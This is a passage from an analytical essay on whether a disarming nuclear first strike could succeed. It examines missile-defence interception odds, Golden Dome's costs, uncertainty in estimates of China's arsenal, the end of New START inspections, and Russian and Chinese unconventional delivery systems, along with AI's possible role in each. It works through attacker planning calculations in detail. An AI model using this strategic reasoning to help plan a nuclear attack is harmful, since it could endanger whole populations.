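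Defences have done better in combat against shorter-range weapons. In April 2024 Israeli and American defences stopped perhaps 60 to 80 percent of the Iranian ballistic missiles that got as far as Israel. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that such results are not evidence that a defence against intercontinental missiles would work. Intercontinental missiles' warheads travel more than twice as fast, and many of Israel's interceptors work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless.

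### Why a depleted force is easier to stop

An attacker that had already destroyed most of the enemy's arsenal would have far fewer missiles to stop. Critics of missile defence usually assume that the arsenal is intact. The table shows how well today's 44 interceptors would do against different numbers of surviving missiles, assuming independent shots and no decoys.

| Surviving warheads | Interceptors per warhead | Chance that none gets through | Average number that land |
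|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 11 | 4 | 63% | 0.5 |
| 22 | 2 | under 1% | 4.5 |
| 44 | 1 | almost nil | 20 |
| 64 | 1 for each of 44 | almost nil | 40 |

At four interceptors per warhead, the system can engage only 11 warheads. But if an American first strike left China with only seven mobile launchers, and each fired one warhead, the existing defence might well stop all seven. The American Physical Society, arguing against the programme, expected GMD and the navy's ship-based interceptors together to greatly outnumber the Chinese missiles that would survive an American first strike, which gives China a reason to build more.

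The attacker also chooses the day, so it can position its defences in advance. The most precise American radar for telling warheads from decoys sits on a floating platform and helps only if the navy has already moved it to the right place. A government planning a first strike could do that and station ships with interceptors along the likely flight paths. It would also know roughly when to expect retaliation, which somewhat weakens the objection that GMD's crews know when a test will happen.

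Pimpale adds that the survivors would be few, scattered and poorly coordinated, and that many would have no anti-satellite weapons. He thinks a defence against this weakened retaliation is plausible with enough AI-assisted research and three to five years of construction, but still considers a defence against an intact arsenal implausible. This argument is strong because the defence needs several fewer interceptors for each weapon destroyed on the ground.

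The argument is much stronger for mobile launchers than for submarines. A launcher carries one missile and its crew may be unable to coordinate with other units, whereas a submarine captain can fire a whole salvo without outside help. If one Borei submarine fired all 64 warheads and all 44 American interceptors hit, 20 warheads would still land.

A submarine can also choose where to fire from, whereas GMD's radars and interceptors lie along the northern routes that land-based missiles would take. The captain could also set off one warhead in space to hide the others from radar. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and GMD's main tracking radars could not follow objects in or behind it. A Russian submarine warhead has about a tenth of that yield, so its cloud would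 presumably be smaller.

### Intercepting missiles from orbit

Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile in its boost phase, before it releases decoys, even if the attacker didn't know in advance where the missile would launch from. But nearly all of them would be too far away at any given moment, as with warheads in orbit. The American Physical Society estimated how many interceptors the United States would need to have at least one within reach of each North Korean missile. Its figures assume perfectly reliable interceptors and no countermeasures.

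| Missile | One missile, no time to decide | Ten missiles, no time to decide | Ten missiles, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The solid-fuel missile burns for less time than the liquid-fuel missile. Even if the interceptor fires almost automatically, it has about 120 seconds to reach the solid-fuel missile, compared with 220 seconds for the liquid-fuel one. With roughly half the flying time, each interceptor can reach about half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the attacker needs four times as many interceptors.

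Stopping ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one only if the missiles launch close together, because other satellites move into place after about 200 seconds. Surviving land-based missiles would therefore be much easier to stop if they were fired one at a time, several minutes apart. A submarine that fired once a minute could launch four missiles within 200 seconds, and one that fired every 15 seconds could launch 14. If the missiles burned as briefly as the Hwasong-18, the attacker would need about 6,400 interceptors in the first case and 22,400 in the second, allowing no time to decide whether to fire them. Intercepting missiles from Russian submarines in the Arctic would also require different orbits from those in the study.

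### Golden Dome's cost, design and schedule

The United States is trying to build part of such a system. In January 2025 Trump ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include many interceptors in space. He said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now estimates about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*.

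The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects and upgrades weapons the military already owns. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a country such as North Korea or a strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add technology that is not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. The government has not published the full design or said how many interceptors it wants in orbit.

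The independent estimate is more than six times as high. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of a system that broadly meets Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The budget analyst Todd Harrison had reached a similar total, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026).

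The CBO had to invent a design for Golden Dome to estimate its cost. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* describes the design's space layer, whose 7,800 interceptors could engage ten missiles at once, with two shots at each. Thin air at low altitude would bring the satellites down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take some 30,000. They would cost $743 billion, with each satellite costing about $22 million before operating costs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes another layer of three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each. At four shots per warhead, those 180 interceptors could engage 45 warheads, fewer than one Borei submarine carries.

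The CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm this system with its current forces. It did not consider whether either could still do so after a first strike had destroyed most of its missiles.

Guetlein says outside analysts simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*, 2026). The official estimate covers a shorter period than the CBO's, and the CBO suggests that the government may be planning a smaller system or paying for parts of it from other budgets. Guetlein has also told Congress that the space interceptors will not go into production if they are unaffordable. Defense One (2026) reports that without them the CBO's total would fall to $448 billion.

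Space interceptors are at an early stage of development. In April 2026 the Space Force announced contracts with 12 companies for prototypes, and it wants a demonstration by 2028. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has since dropped several firms, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition because of poor results in the first round of tests.

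### What AI could and could not improve

AI could help most where the attacker has useful data but too little time. The attacker could fire interceptors at each warhead one at a time and stop after a hit, instead of firing four at once. This would cut the average number needed for 20 warheads from 80 to about 35, with the same 43 percent chance of stopping them all. But the sensors must be able to confirm a hit, and the warheads must be in flight long enough for repeated shots. The United States has never tested GMD in this way.

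Faster decisions would also reduce the number of interceptors needed in orbit. The American Physical Society thinks machine learning and better sensors might save some time, though nobody has worked out how much. Eliminating all 30 seconds of decision time would cut the number of interceptors needed against ten solid-fuel missiles from 36,000 to 16,000, but the weapon would then fire with almost no human check. Software can't extend the remaining 120 seconds or keep a satellite above one place.

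Telling decoys from warheads is harder to improve. Software can combine radar and infrared data to find differences that people miss, but until the last few seconds the kill vehicle's sensors show each object only as a point of light. If a warhead is inside a balloon identical to the empty ones around it, there may be no difference to find. The victim could test such balloons indoors, so the attacker would have no recordings to train the software on.

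Pimpale proposes using lasers to distinguish decoys from warheads. A laser pulse would vaporise a thin layer of each object's surface, and the recoil would push a light decoy off course while hardly moving a heavy warhead. He considers lasers more promising for this than for destroying warheads, because distinguishing them takes much less energy. This is a better idea than relying on improvements in image recognition, but no country has deployed such a system.

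Pimpale also expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million and to let each one carry tens of kill vehicles. He thinks it highly likely that such interceptors could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If 300 interceptors carried ten kill vehicles apiece, the attacker would have nine for each of the 320 warheads and a 78 percent chance of stopping them all, provided the shots were independent. If each warhead were accompanied by nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have fewer than one kill vehicle per object.

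### A constellation of 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale's most ambitious proposal is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He assumes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors and that stopping ten launched from the same place takes all 100,000. The American Physical Society's figures imply that 100,000 interceptors could engage more missiles than that, about 27 solid-fuel missiles at once, even with 30 seconds allowed for deciding whether to fire. A constellation of that size could therefore, in principle, handle all the missiles from one submarine.

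Pimpale's cost estimate is much harder to accept. It puts 100,000 interceptors at $20 billion, assuming each takes $100,000 to build and about as much to launch. At the CBO's average price, they would cost $2.2 trillion. Cheaper launches explain little of the difference, since launches make up less than 5 percent of the CBO's figure. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for space interceptors that never reached orbit, and assumes that mass production and AI would cut the price by about 90 percent.

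The American Physical Society puts the planned cost of SpaceX's mass-produced Starlink satellites at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. At that rate, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $300 billion. This is 15 times Pimpale's figure, but a superpower could pay it over several years. The interceptors might also have to be heavier. A paper by David Wright, as summarised in defensehub's article "Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem", puts the necessary mass at about 2.5 tonnes.

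In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) argue that space interceptors would be expensive yet brittle, and that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. The victim could use missiles that burn for less time or change direction while their engines are running, launch decoy rockets alongside the real ones, or destroy satellites to open a gap in the defence. Pimpale replies that a badly damaged force would have few anti-satellite weapons left, which is reasonable for the hours after a first strike.

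A constellation of space-based interceptors would not help while it was being built. Even if each rocket carried 100 tonnes, 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would take 1,000 launches, or about one every day or two for three to five years. The rival's forces would be intact throughout. The American Physical Society warns that an adversary might attack or sabotage the first interceptors to keep the system from becoming effective. A government that expected the finished constellation to make it defenceless would have a strong reason to do so.

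Pimpale accepts that nobody could disguise such a constellation, and says it suits an open bid for superiority better than a secret one. But he considers a surprise attack on a force still at its bases the most feasible kind. A rival that had watched the interceptors go up for three years could keep more of its launchers and submarines dispersed, and buy weapons that bypass the defences by air or underwater.

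## What if the attacker has miscounted the arsenal?

Every calculation so far has started from a list of targets, such as China's 132 intercontinental road-mobile launchers and 343 silos. Those numbers are estimates, so an attacker could destroy everything on its list and still face retaliation from weapons missing from it.

The attacker may be wrong about four quantities, and each mistake has different consequences. If it underestimates the total number of warheads, the victim can load more of them than expected during a long crisis, but warheads in a bunker can't be used to retaliate without missiles. The number of warheads already on missiles determines how much the victim could fire on the first day. Spare missiles let a surviving launcher fire again. Undiscovered sites are the worst problem because the attacker won't target them.

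### How analysts estimate China's arsenal

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so outsiders estimate it from several kinds of evidence. One is China's stock of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that warheads need. Kristensen and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that China has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. At three to four kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for roughly 725 to 970 warheads.

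Fissile material may not limit China's arsenal for long. By some estimates, two new Chinese breeder reactors could produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for another 80 to 110 warheads. China says the reactors are for civilian use, but it has not reported its civilian plutonium stock since 2017. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume.

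Satellite images help analysts count launchers, though often indirectly. Kristensen and colleagues infer about 28 launchers for the DF-41, China's newest deployed intercontinental missile, from the number of garages at its bases, but some garages may be empty and some launchers may be elsewhere. Chinese bases tend to follow standard layouts, which makes them easier to recognise, but a recent expansion at a base in Anhui province doesn't look like any other known missile base.

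Parades show equipment that satellites might miss, but only what the government chooses to display. In September 2025 China paraded a missile called the DF-61 on a launcher that looked identical to the DF-41's. An analyst who treated them as separate forces might count the same launchers twice.

Governments also have informants and intercepted communications, but they rarely publish this evidence, and their estimates may lean towards the worst case. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s.

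### The claim of 3,000 warheads

The best-known dispute over China's arsenal began with a study of its missile tunnels by Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor and former Pentagon strategist, and about two dozen students. They were already working on it in December 2009, when Chinese state television reported that the country's missile force had more than 3,000 miles of tunnels, including deep bases meant to withstand several nuclear attacks. The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011) describes how the group spent three years translating military journals, searching satellite images and watching a television drama about missile troops. Karber argued from the scale of the tunnels and the growing number of missiles that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads.

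In December 2011 Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, compared that number with the materials China would have needed.

| | Needed for 3,000 warheads | Estimated Chinese stock in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 9 to 12 tons | 1.8 tons |
| Highly enriched uranium | 45 to 75 tons | 16 tons |

Kristensen estimated that China had about 240 warheads and fewer than 180 missiles and aircraft to deliver them. One supposed missile site near Kunming had tunnel entrances and roads too narrow for the launchers that Karber's team said were there.

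The documentary evidence was no better. Kulacki's *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011) traced the high warhead numbers from Chinese bloggers to a 1995 Hong Kong magazine, and from there, probably, to a 1986 article by an American naval officer, so the various Chinese sources may all have been repeating one American's guess. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) traced the claims about fissile material to a mid-1990s post on an online discussion board. Kristensen's *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* reports that General Robert Kehler, who then led US Strategic Command, also rejected the high estimates.

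A long tunnel network does not imply a large arsenal. Kulacki told reporters that China might think it needed fewer warheads if its missiles were better protected. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) pointed to an American plan from the late 1970s to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 silos, or 23 silos for each missile. Zhang concluded in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"* that the tunnels protected a few hundred weapons from a first strike.

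The critics were right about the 3,000 warheads, but their calculation can't reassure an attacker, because fissile-material estimates can rule out thousands of secret warheads but not a few dozen. Twenty hidden launchers with one warhead each would need only 60 to 80 kilograms of plutonium. The estimate of China's stock has risen by 1.1 tonnes since 2011, more than ten times that amount, although the Pentagon believes China has produced no large quantities for weapons since the early 1990s.

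### The silo fields and their missing missiles

China began building its three new silo fields in March 2020. The public learned of them in 2021, when several non-governmental groups, including the Federation of American Scientists, found them in commercial satellite images. The fields cover almost 3,000 square kilometres of desert.

This discovery is good evidence that a country can't build hundreds of silos in secret, but weaker evidence that it can't hide smaller sites. Kristensen and colleagues have found underground installations that might store warheads at two of the fields, but none at the third, near Yulin. They think one may exist farther away. An attacker who wanted to destroy the warheads for Yulin's 90 silos would have to know whether it exists and where it is.

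It is also hard to tell what a silo contains. In spring 2024, structures covered more than 30 silos at Yumen, but they were too low for crews to load missiles beneath them. US intelligence had reported that corruption left some silos with faulty lids, and Kristensen and colleagues connect the structures to repairs. Korda (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's claim of more than 100 loaded silos may rest on informants or intercepted signals rather than images.

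If exactly 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles, an attacker that aims two warheads at every silo uses 440 warheads on empty ones. It could avoid this by attacking only the silos it believes are loaded. But if its analysts have a 99 percent chance of identifying each loaded silo, they will miss one on average.

### Why the latest estimates agree

The Pentagon and the Federation now give similar totals for China's warheads, but differ on other parts of the force.

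| | US Department of Defense, 2025 report | Kristensen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | low 600s through 2024 | about 620 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 550 | 475 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 400 | over 300 launchers may have them |
| DF-26 launchers | 300 | about 300 |
| DF-26 missiles | 550 | no separate estimate |

By the Pentagon's figures, at least 150 of China's launchers for intercontinental missiles have no missile, while its DF-26 force has 250 more missiles than launchers. Counting launchers would therefore overstate how many missiles China could fire at the United States and understate how many it could fire at Guam. If ten DF-26 launchers survived and each had one spare missile within reach, they could fire 20 missiles, though most DF-26s probably have conventional missions.

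The three matching figures for total warheads provide much less confirmation than three independent counts would. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's number from the forces they observe only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gives 620, as Choi (2026) reported in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. But SIPRI explains that its tables summarise work its authors published with the Federation.

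The number of warheads on missiles is even less certain. Kristensen (2026) bases the estimate of 34 partly on American reports about exercises and on private remarks by officials about submarine patrols.

The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, so production would have to be several times faster to reach that total. An attacker planning years ahead would have to allow for both the faster and the slower growth.

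### What ended with New START

The United States and Russia used to have much better information about each other's arsenals. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location of each. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each country had to notify the other when it moved one between bases.

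The treaty also allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. During ten of these, inspectors at an operational base could choose a missile and count its warheads, which no satellite can do. If 10 of 100 missiles secretly carried extra warheads, inspectors who checked ten at random would have about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of them.

These checks had large gaps. They did not cover warheads in storage or Russia's shorter-range weapons, and, as Lieber and Press note, the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so they would have missed a secret one, although any missile that satellites spotted outside the declared locations would have been evidence of cheating.

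Most of this information had stopped arriving before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry ended the legal limits, the right to restart inspections, and each country's promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites. Lieber and Press estimated that the United States could add one to two thousand warheads to its existing missiles and bombers once the treaty ended.

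The loss of inspections makes a strike harder for an attacker to plan, because the last detailed lists are now four years old, and it makes the other side's intentions harder for the defender to judge. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in November 2026. China has never accepted limits on the size of its arsenal.

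### Why found targets don't reveal how many are missing

The attacker doesn't know how many launchers China has, so it can't be sure what share of them it has found. Tracking 131 of 132 known launchers is a 99 percent success rate only if China has no others.

Comparing two separate samples, as biologists do when they count fish, partly solves this problem. Suppose that radar finds 80 launchers and cameras find 75, with 60 on both lists. The cameras found three-quarters of the launchers that the radar found. If the two methods are independent, the cameras probably found about three-quarters of the whole force, so the total is about 100. Together the methods found 95, which leaves about five undetected.

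Now suppose another 20 launchers are in a tunnel that neither sensor can see into. Neither list would change, so the calculation would still give 100 when the true number was 120. A better search of the roads wouldn't correct the error.

### How a hidden group limits confidence

Suppose that an attacker is certain to destroy all 100 launchers it knows about, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the victim has a hidden group elsewhere. Then

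chance of complete success = chance that no hidden group exists × chance of destroying every known launcher

which is 0.90 × 1, or 90 percent. No improvement in the attacker's weapons or tracking of known launchers can raise it further. If the chance of destroying every known launcher is 95 percent, the result falls to 85.5 percent.

Only better information about the hidden group can raise the ceiling. The next table shows how far it rises after a further search that finds nothing.

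| Chance that the search would find a hidden group | Remaining chance that one exists | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A thorough search helps a great deal, but the attacker has to know how thorough it was. If the group would have an even chance of being somewhere the sensors can't see, a hundred searches that find nothing still leave about a 5 percent chance that it exists. The original 10 percent estimate is also a judgement, and two intelligence agencies could reasonably choose 2 percent and 20 percent.

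The limit is less strict for an attacker that can tolerate or stop some retaliation. A leader willing to be hit by ten warheads could ignore eight hidden missiles with one warhead each, but not four DF-41s with three each. In the earlier calculation, today's American interceptors had a 94 percent chance of stopping seven warheads without decoys. If the hidden group could fire only seven such warheads, the limit would rise from 90 to 99.4 percent.

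### Could AI find the missing sites?

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors make concealment harder, and this may also apply to hidden reserves. A launcher depends on crews, maintenance, communications and warhead deliveries, which leave traces over many years, and the attacker needs to notice only one trace. Software could search old satellite images for fresh digging and compare it with construction contracts, military journals and road traffic.

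Some Chinese researchers share this concern. Actualno, summarising the *New York Times* investigation, reports fears that American AI could make China's missiles easier to find and a first strike look more feasible. But La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate the missiles, especially the mobile or hidden ones.

Karber's students built a database of 1.4 million words, partly by scanning books page by page. AI could process far more material in much less time. But the project's warhead numbers were wrong because writers had copied one another, and a program that counted each copy as confirmation would have made the mistake more convincing. A defender could also plant false documents. And good commercial images may not exist from the years when China dug its older tunnels.

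Blind tests would provide better evidence than a growing list of discoveries. The United States could hide some of its own launchers and ask analysts who did not know the locations to find them. If 20 were hidden and the analysts found them all, the result would still be statistically compatible with a true success rate of 86 percent. To show that the rate was at least 99 percent, they would have to find about 300 launchers without a miss. Even then, the result might not apply to China, which might hide its launchers differently.

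The attacker could also try to account for every missile that leaves a factory. If it could match each one to a known launcher, a storage site or a test flight, few would be left over for a secret force. Chinese sites connected with missile production and the missile force have expanded by 21 million square feet since early 2020, according to a CNN investigation that Kristensen and colleagues cite. To rule out a hidden group of ten missiles, the attacker would have to count that growing industry's output with an error of fewer than ten.

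## Could unconventional delivery systems survive the attack?

An attacker that correctly counted every ballistic missile and bomber could still be hit by other weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. China has tested a missile that carries a glider most of the way around the world before releasing it. Writers on deterrence also discuss bombs hidden in a rival's country and doomsday devices that would devastate the world, including the country that built them.

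To hedge against a disarming strike, each system has to survive the attack, receive an order or be able to act without one, get past the enemy's defences, and arrive soon enough to matter.

| System | Survives a first strike? | Needs command links? | Evades defences? | Arrives soon enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Probably, if its submarine is at sea; not in port | Yes, unless it is partly automatic | Missile defences are useless against it, but sonar may hear it | Three to four days over its full range |
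| Burevestnik | Only if launched before its base is hit | Yes | It avoids interceptors in space, but fighters could shoot it down | 8 to 15 hours |
| Fractional-orbital missile | No better than other missiles in silos | Yes | It can come from the south, away from the main US defences | About an hour |
| Hidden device | Yes, unless the attacker finds it | Yes, unless its guardians can act alone | Yes | Immediately |
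| Doomsday device | Yes, if it is hidden or buried deep enough | No, if it is automatic | Yes | Fallout takes hours to years to do its harm |

Slow retaliation can still deter, because a weapon that reaches a city on the fourth day does as much damage as one that arrives in the first hour. But the delay gives the attacker time to hunt for the weapon and to threaten the victim's surviving cities unless the victim's government recalls it.

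### Poseidon's tests and its submarine

President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon in 2018. In late October 2025 he claimed that the navy had successfully tested the torpedo, launching it from a submarine and starting its reactor for the first time. According to Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, Putin said only that the reactor ran "for a certain period of time", and did not claim that the torpedo had crossed an ocean. In May 2026, TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* quoted him as saying that work on Poseidon and Burevestnik was in its final stage. He repeated this about Poseidon in July. Portal Obronny's *2M39 Posejdon* notes that Russia has postponed the torpedo's entry into service several times, and that reports in 2019 already described it as nearly ready.

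The *Khabarovsk*, the submarine built to carry Poseidon, is also late. Russia planned to have it in service by 2020, but Nilsen, citing Russian military blogs, reports that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026. It still has to finish its trials and be accepted by the navy, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. Russian experts quoted in 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) expect delivery within a year or two and the first Poseidons on combat duty before 2030.

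Published figures for Poseidon's length are 20 and 24 metres, and those for its top speed range from 60 to 100 knots. At 60 to 70 knots, it would take 77 to 90 hours to cover its claimed range of 10,000 kilometres. Dmitry Boltenkov, one of the Russian experts, says that only certain torpedoes could catch it, and only with extreme luck. But a navy guarding a port can wait for Poseidon to arrive instead of chasing it. Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic* reports that Western experts disagree about whether the torpedo is so noisy at high speed that NATO sonar would quickly detect it. If it had to slow to 20 km/h to stay quiet, the same journey would take three weeks.

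Boltenkov also says that a Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal. This would be its most useful feature for surviving a first strike, because the attacker would have to find six small objects instead of one submarine. Getting the signal to it would be difficult, because very-low-frequency radio fades within a few tens of metres of the surface. A torpedo at its claimed depth of 1,000 metres would have to rise, trail an aerial or act without an order. Honrada, in *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, cites Thomas Siu's conjecture, in the US naval magazine *Proceedings*, that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, Russia's reserve command system. Another navy might also find an armed torpedo left unattended for months, and resting it on the seabed might breach a 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons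 there.

Honrada also cites the naval analyst Norman Polmar's estimate that Russia intends to build 30 Poseidons for four submarines. If each submarine carried six, as the *Khabarovsk* reportedly can, at least six Poseidons would always be ashore. A single submarine on patrol would carry fewer weapons than the ten that a fairly tolerant leader might accept, but each could be very large. Portal Obronny gives a yield of two megatons, though it notes that some sources give much less. If devastated area grows with yield to the power of two-thirds, six two-megaton warheads exploding in the air would devastate about as much land as 44 warheads of 100 kilotons. They would do less blast damage if they exploded underwater.

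The most dramatic Russian claim is that one Poseidon could raise a radioactive wave up to 500 metres high, and that such weapons could flood both American coasts. The energy required makes this very doubtful. Lifting a wall of water 500 metres high and one kilometre thick takes about 0.3 megatons of energy for every kilometre of coast. Even if all the energy of a two-megaton explosion went into the wave, it could raise only about seven kilometres of such a wall. Poseidon could still destroy a port or a naval base and contaminate the surrounding area.

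### Burevestnik's flight and its launch site

Burevestnik probably uses a small reactor to heat the air that drives it, so fuel doesn't limit its range. General Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, reported in October 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is an average of about 930 km/h, slower than sound.

The independent evidence is thinner. Norway's military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026), but that doesn't necessarily confirm its length. Russia released no video. *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, which draws on reporting by The Insider, says that US intelligence and Western analysts knew of at least 13 tests by 2019 and considered only two even partly successful. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin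 and top general say* describes an explosion at a naval test range in August 2019 that killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik.

After the 2025 flight, Putin ordered preparations for deployment and later announced that the trials were complete. But in August 2026 Nilsen reported that tracking aircraft and ships had gathered around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia launches the missile, apparently for more test flights.

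*Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth 2024) describes how Decker Eveleth used commercial satellite images to find a likely Burevestnik deployment site about 300 miles north of Moscow, next to a large nuclear storage facility. Reuters reported that the site had nine launch pads. An attacker could aim two warheads at each pad using 18 warheads, about 1 percent of those the United States has deployed. A few more could cover the storage facility.

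Russia could try to launch the missiles on warning. Unlike ballistic missiles, they could in principle circle while its leaders checked whether the alarm was real. But the engine is believed to leave a radioactive trail, and there is no public sign that a missile could land safely once launched. The same problems rule out keeping some in the air during a crisis, as the United States once did with its bombers.

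Once in flight, Burevestnik could avoid radars and approach from an unexpected direction. Euronews' *Rússia testa novo míssil nuclear. "Único no mundo", realça Putin* (2025) reports that British intelligence credits it with global range and almost unlimited flight time, while Western experts consider it as vulnerable as any other missile. These assessments are compatible because long range allows a roundabout route, which also gives fighters more hours to look for the missile. A low-flying cruise missile is hard to find, but a fighter that finds a subsonic one has a good chance of shooting it down.

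### China's orbital-glide test

A fractional-orbital missile puts its payload into low orbit and brings it down before it completes a full circuit. The Soviet Union kept 18 of these missiles in silos from 1969 to 1983, partly because they could reach the United States from the south, where it had few warning radars.

In July 2021 China tested a version that released a hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. The US Department of Defense said the system flew about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes. General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, told CBS News that the glider travelled around the world and came down near a target in China. China's foreign ministry called the event a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. Neither government has published flight data that would show whether it was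 a weapon or a spacecraft, and the technology for surviving re-entry is useful for both.

The southern route from China to the United States is roughly 29,000 kilometres and would take a little over an hour, about twice as long as the northern one. The glider would avoid most of the American radars and interceptors, which face north. But before launch, a fractional-orbital missile is as easy to destroy as any other missile in the same silo, so the southern route would only help weapons that survived the first strike reach their targets.

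The US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast in 2025 that China might have 60 of these weapons by 2035. The agency has overestimated China's arsenal before, but 60 would be too many for an attacker to ignore.

Keeping warheads in orbit permanently would separate them from the silos. However, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids it, and the attacker could track each satellite unless the defender had disguised it. Pimpale discusses disguised orbital weapons as a tool for the attacker, who would need to keep the secret only until a date it chose, while a defender would have to keep it for decades.

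### Bombs hidden in advance

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay about AI and deterrence, argues that even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons that a rival had smuggled in and positioned before the war. It mentions the possibility in passing, alongside coastal torpedoes and stealth bombers, and does not examine whether a government would want to smuggle in weapons this way.

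The idea of hiding nuclear weapons in a rival's country dates back to at least 1951, when American intelligence agencies wrote an estimate of the danger of a clandestine Soviet attack. No nuclear power has admitted to doing this, though individuals have made claims of this kind. In 2017 Viktor Baranets, a retired Russian colonel, wrote that Russia was planting nuclear missiles on the seabed off the American coast. The Kremlin's spokesman dismissed the story.

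Attacking the triad would not reduce the chance that the other side has a nuclear device it could deliver by unconventional means. Like the chance of a hidden group of launchers, this limits how confident the attacker can be of complete success.

But the defender may reject the idea because of custody alone. A few people far from home would control a working nuclear weapon that their government could not properly guard, inspect or repair. The attacker might be able to block an order to use it, but if they could act without an order, one person's mistake or betrayal could start a nuclear war. China's leaders, who keep nearly all their warheads in central storage, seem especially unlikely to accept that risk.

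Discovery would be disastrous too. If a country hid ten devices and each had a 1 percent chance of discovery per year, there would be a 63 percent chance that the rival would find at least one within ten years. The rival would have no reason to believe that the device was meant only for retaliation, because a bomb that needs no flight time is also ideal for killing a government without warning. Finding it could therefore provoke the first strike that the devices were meant to guard against.

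Secrecy also undermines the threat, because a hidden device can't deter a rival who doesn't suspect it exists. The rival could dismiss an announcement without proof as a bluff, and any proof would help it search for the device. At most, this approach could create a vague suspicion, which an attacker may feel even if the defender has hidden nothing.

### Threats to destroy everyone

After a disarming strike, the victim's leaders might see little point in retaliating, because they could not undo the attack and firing their few remaining weapons could bring a second attack on their cities. An attacker might count on that hesitation. The strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme solution in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary doomsday machine would destroy all human life automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The victim's leaders would have no decision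 to make, so an attacker could not count on them to hesitate.

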